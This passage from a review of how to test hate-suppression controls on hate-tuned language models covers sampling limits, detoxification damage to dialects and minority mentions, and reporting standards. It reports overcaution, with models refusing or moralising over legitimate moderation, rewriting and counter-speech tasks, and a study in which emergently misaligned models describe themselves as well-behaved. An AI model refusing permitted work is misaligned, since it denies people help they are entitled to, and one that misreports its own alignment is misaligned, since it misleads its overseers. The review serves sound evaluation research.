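If 2% of users' prompts contain it, the rate in use is 0.02 × 20%, or 0.4%. This is above the 0.37% limit from the 800 clean answers but doesn't contradict it, because that limit covers only r_plain.

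Repeating a few questions has the same weakness. Suppose that only a tenth of all possible questions ever elicit hate from a model. Eight questions chosen at random would all miss that tenth 43% of the time, no matter how many answers the researchers collected to each. With 80 questions, the chance would be about 0.02%. But a larger random sample helps only if it includes the relevant prompts, and a general collection of questions may contain nothing that looks like a forum thread.

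### Why asking the model is no test

Asking a model whether it is harmful would take much less work than testing it, and the answer would sometimes be right. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each resulting model 350 questions, many of them about stereotypes, discrimination and other sensitive social topics. They also gave each model descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a harmful one, and asked which it resembled more.

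Models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice chose the harmful description 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the well-behaved description, yet they gave at least one harmful response in ten tries on 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. The insecure-code model, when shown one of its own harmful answers and a harmless substitute, picked its own as the more likely answer only 14% of the time.

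On a separate self-rating from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the same three models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen model. The self-reports therefore gave some warning, but a reviewer could not rely on them. The split between the two groups also appeared, less sharply, in Llama 3.1 70B. Weckauff and colleagues don't know which property of the training data causes the split, so there is no way to predict how a model trained on hate speech would describe itself.

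### Damage to dialects and to mentions of minorities

A control can pass every test for hateful output and still make a model worse for the people it was supposed to protect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied this damage in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* by applying four controls to GPT-2 Medium: further training on non-toxic comments, using a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal values, combining the model's scores with a second model's, and choosing the least toxic of ten outputs.

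They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets, some mentioning minorities and some written in African-American English. To compare dialects, they used the same tweets in African-American English and in what they call White-Aligned English, so a difference in subject can't explain the result. The first three controls raised perplexity on all the harmless tweets, but more on those in African-American English or mentioning minorities. Adjusting GPT-2's internal values, for instance, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. The fourth control leaves the model unchanged, so it can't affect the model's perplexity.

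Stronger control widened the gap. Without any control, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on the matching tweets. At the highest strength that Xu and colleagues plotted for the second-model method, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting is extreme, but at ordinary settings their human raters found that all four controls, while producing less toxic text than plain GPT-2, were more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English.

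The labels seem to be the cause. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so both the dialect and mentions of minorities are more common in text labelled toxic. A control built from those labels steers the model away from both, as well as from abuse. The link between minority mentions and abuse would be especially strong in a hate corpus, where nearly every mention of the targeted groups is an attack. Some of the general loss of quality probably has a different cause, which is that the model was trained on news-site comments and tested on tweets.

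Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar damage in a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained copies on web text after removing documents with high Perspective scores, and also filtered the output with a separate classifier. The table shows the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, according to Perspective.

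| Control | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest filtering of the training text | 17% | 41% |
| Filtering the output | 5% | 31% |
| Both | 1% | 8% |

Human raters agreed that the controls reduced toxicity, but after strong controls they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be false alarms. Of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the automatic score further might therefore remove harmless mentions of gay people but little actual abuse.

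The automatic scores were also misleading when used to compare dialects. After the strictest training filter, the chance of a continuation being scored as toxic was 22% for prompts in African-American English and 14% for prompts in White-Aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 for African-American English and 0.04 for White-Aligned English on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples each.

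The strictest filter removed 78% of the training documents and raised the model's loss to about that of a model a third of its size. The increase in loss was larger for text about women than for text about men, although the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. It was largest of all for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about the other ethnic groups tested.

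A small increase in loss is not proof that a control is harmless, however. Welbl and colleagues show that an output filter can suppress a subject almost completely and hardly affect the loss. If the filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε, then for a text of n tokens

$$\text{increase in loss per token} \le -\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

Suppose a filter rejects 99% of texts that mention a certain religion and accepts all others. For a text of 100 tokens, the average loss per token can rise by at most ln(100) / 100, or about 0.05. Because the loss can rise so little even when the filter removes most text about a group, researchers should also count how often the controlled model mentions each group in harmless contexts, and have people read a sample of what it writes.

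### Refusing legitimate work

To fight hate speech, moderators label it, researchers summarise it, and campaigners write counter-speech, which answers it with facts and arguments. A model that refuses whenever a prompt contains abuse cannot help with any of these tasks.

In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite toxic posts without the toxicity. Between 2.7% and 32.5% of requests failed, depending on the model and the collection of posts, counting both outright refusals and rewrites with added moral advice. The failure rates were highest for a collection containing many group names.

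To see which groups were affected most, they compared each category's share of the refusals with its share of the original posts:

$$R_c = \frac{\text{share of refusals that concern category } c}{\text{share of all posts that concern category } c}$$

The ratio is a category's share of refusals divided by its share of posts, so if 10% of the posts and 15% of the refusals concern religion, the ratio is 1.5. It averaged 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. A moderator handling attacks on migrants or religious minorities would therefore get less help than one handling sexist posts. The refused posts were also more toxic than average, which may explain part of the difference between categories.

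According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), safety training can cause such refusals by linking refusal to harmless features of harmful requests. For example, if most training prompts that mention Muslims are hateful, a model may learn to refuse prompts that contain the word. Training a hate-tuned model to refuse would carry the same risk unless the data also included harmless requests about the same groups.

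Large, recent models can also refuse legitimate tasks. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that GPT-5 refused 22.16% of the items, including counter-speech and satire, in a test of detecting hate in combined images and text. Refusals fell to 6.54% with a new detection method that explicitly presents the task as judging content. Studies that exclude refusals from their accuracy figures would hide these failures.

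A control can also make a model's replies worse without causing it to refuse. *Is Safer Better?* (Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues, 2024) had Mistral-7B-Instruct write counter-speech to 227 messages from a white supremacist forum, with and without a general instruction to be safe and positive. Human raters found that replies written with the instruction had fewer supporting arguments and weaker logic, and seemed no safer. The safety finding applies only to counter-speech, because without the instruction the same model gave unsafe replies to 64 of 113 prompts written to provoke them.

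### The minimum a study should report

A credible claim that a control works on a hate-tuned model needs at least these results:

- The rate of hateful output from the starting, neutral-tuned, hate-tuned and controlled models on the same prompts, with the numbers of prompts and answers, and an upper limit wherever the count is zero.
- Separate rates for plain prompts, matched prompts with the forum's topics, format and tone, and direct requests for hateful text. If the control used a training request, the study should add that request, its paraphrases and its opposite.
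- The spread across at least five fine-tuned copies of each model, including any copies in which the control failed.
- Human labels for a sample of each model's output, including answers that the scorer passed, with results for each targeted group.
- Refusals and incoherent answers as categories of their own, so that neither can pass for civility.
- Success rates on legitimate tasks such as labelling hate speech, rewriting it and writing counter-speech, along with ordinary questions about the same groups.
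- The change in loss on harmless text about each group and in the relevant dialects, together with human ratings of what the model writes about them.

If the developers plan to release the weights, they should also repeat the main tests after fine-tuning the model on harmless data, since that can make it more likely to generate hateful text.

A study that can't do all this can make a narrower claim. It could report, for example, that the model produced no hateful text in 800 answers to ordinary questions, with an upper limit of 0.37% on the rate. That is useful if the model will only ever receive ordinary questions. To claim that the control removed the behaviour, researchers need to have tried the prompts most likely to bring it back.
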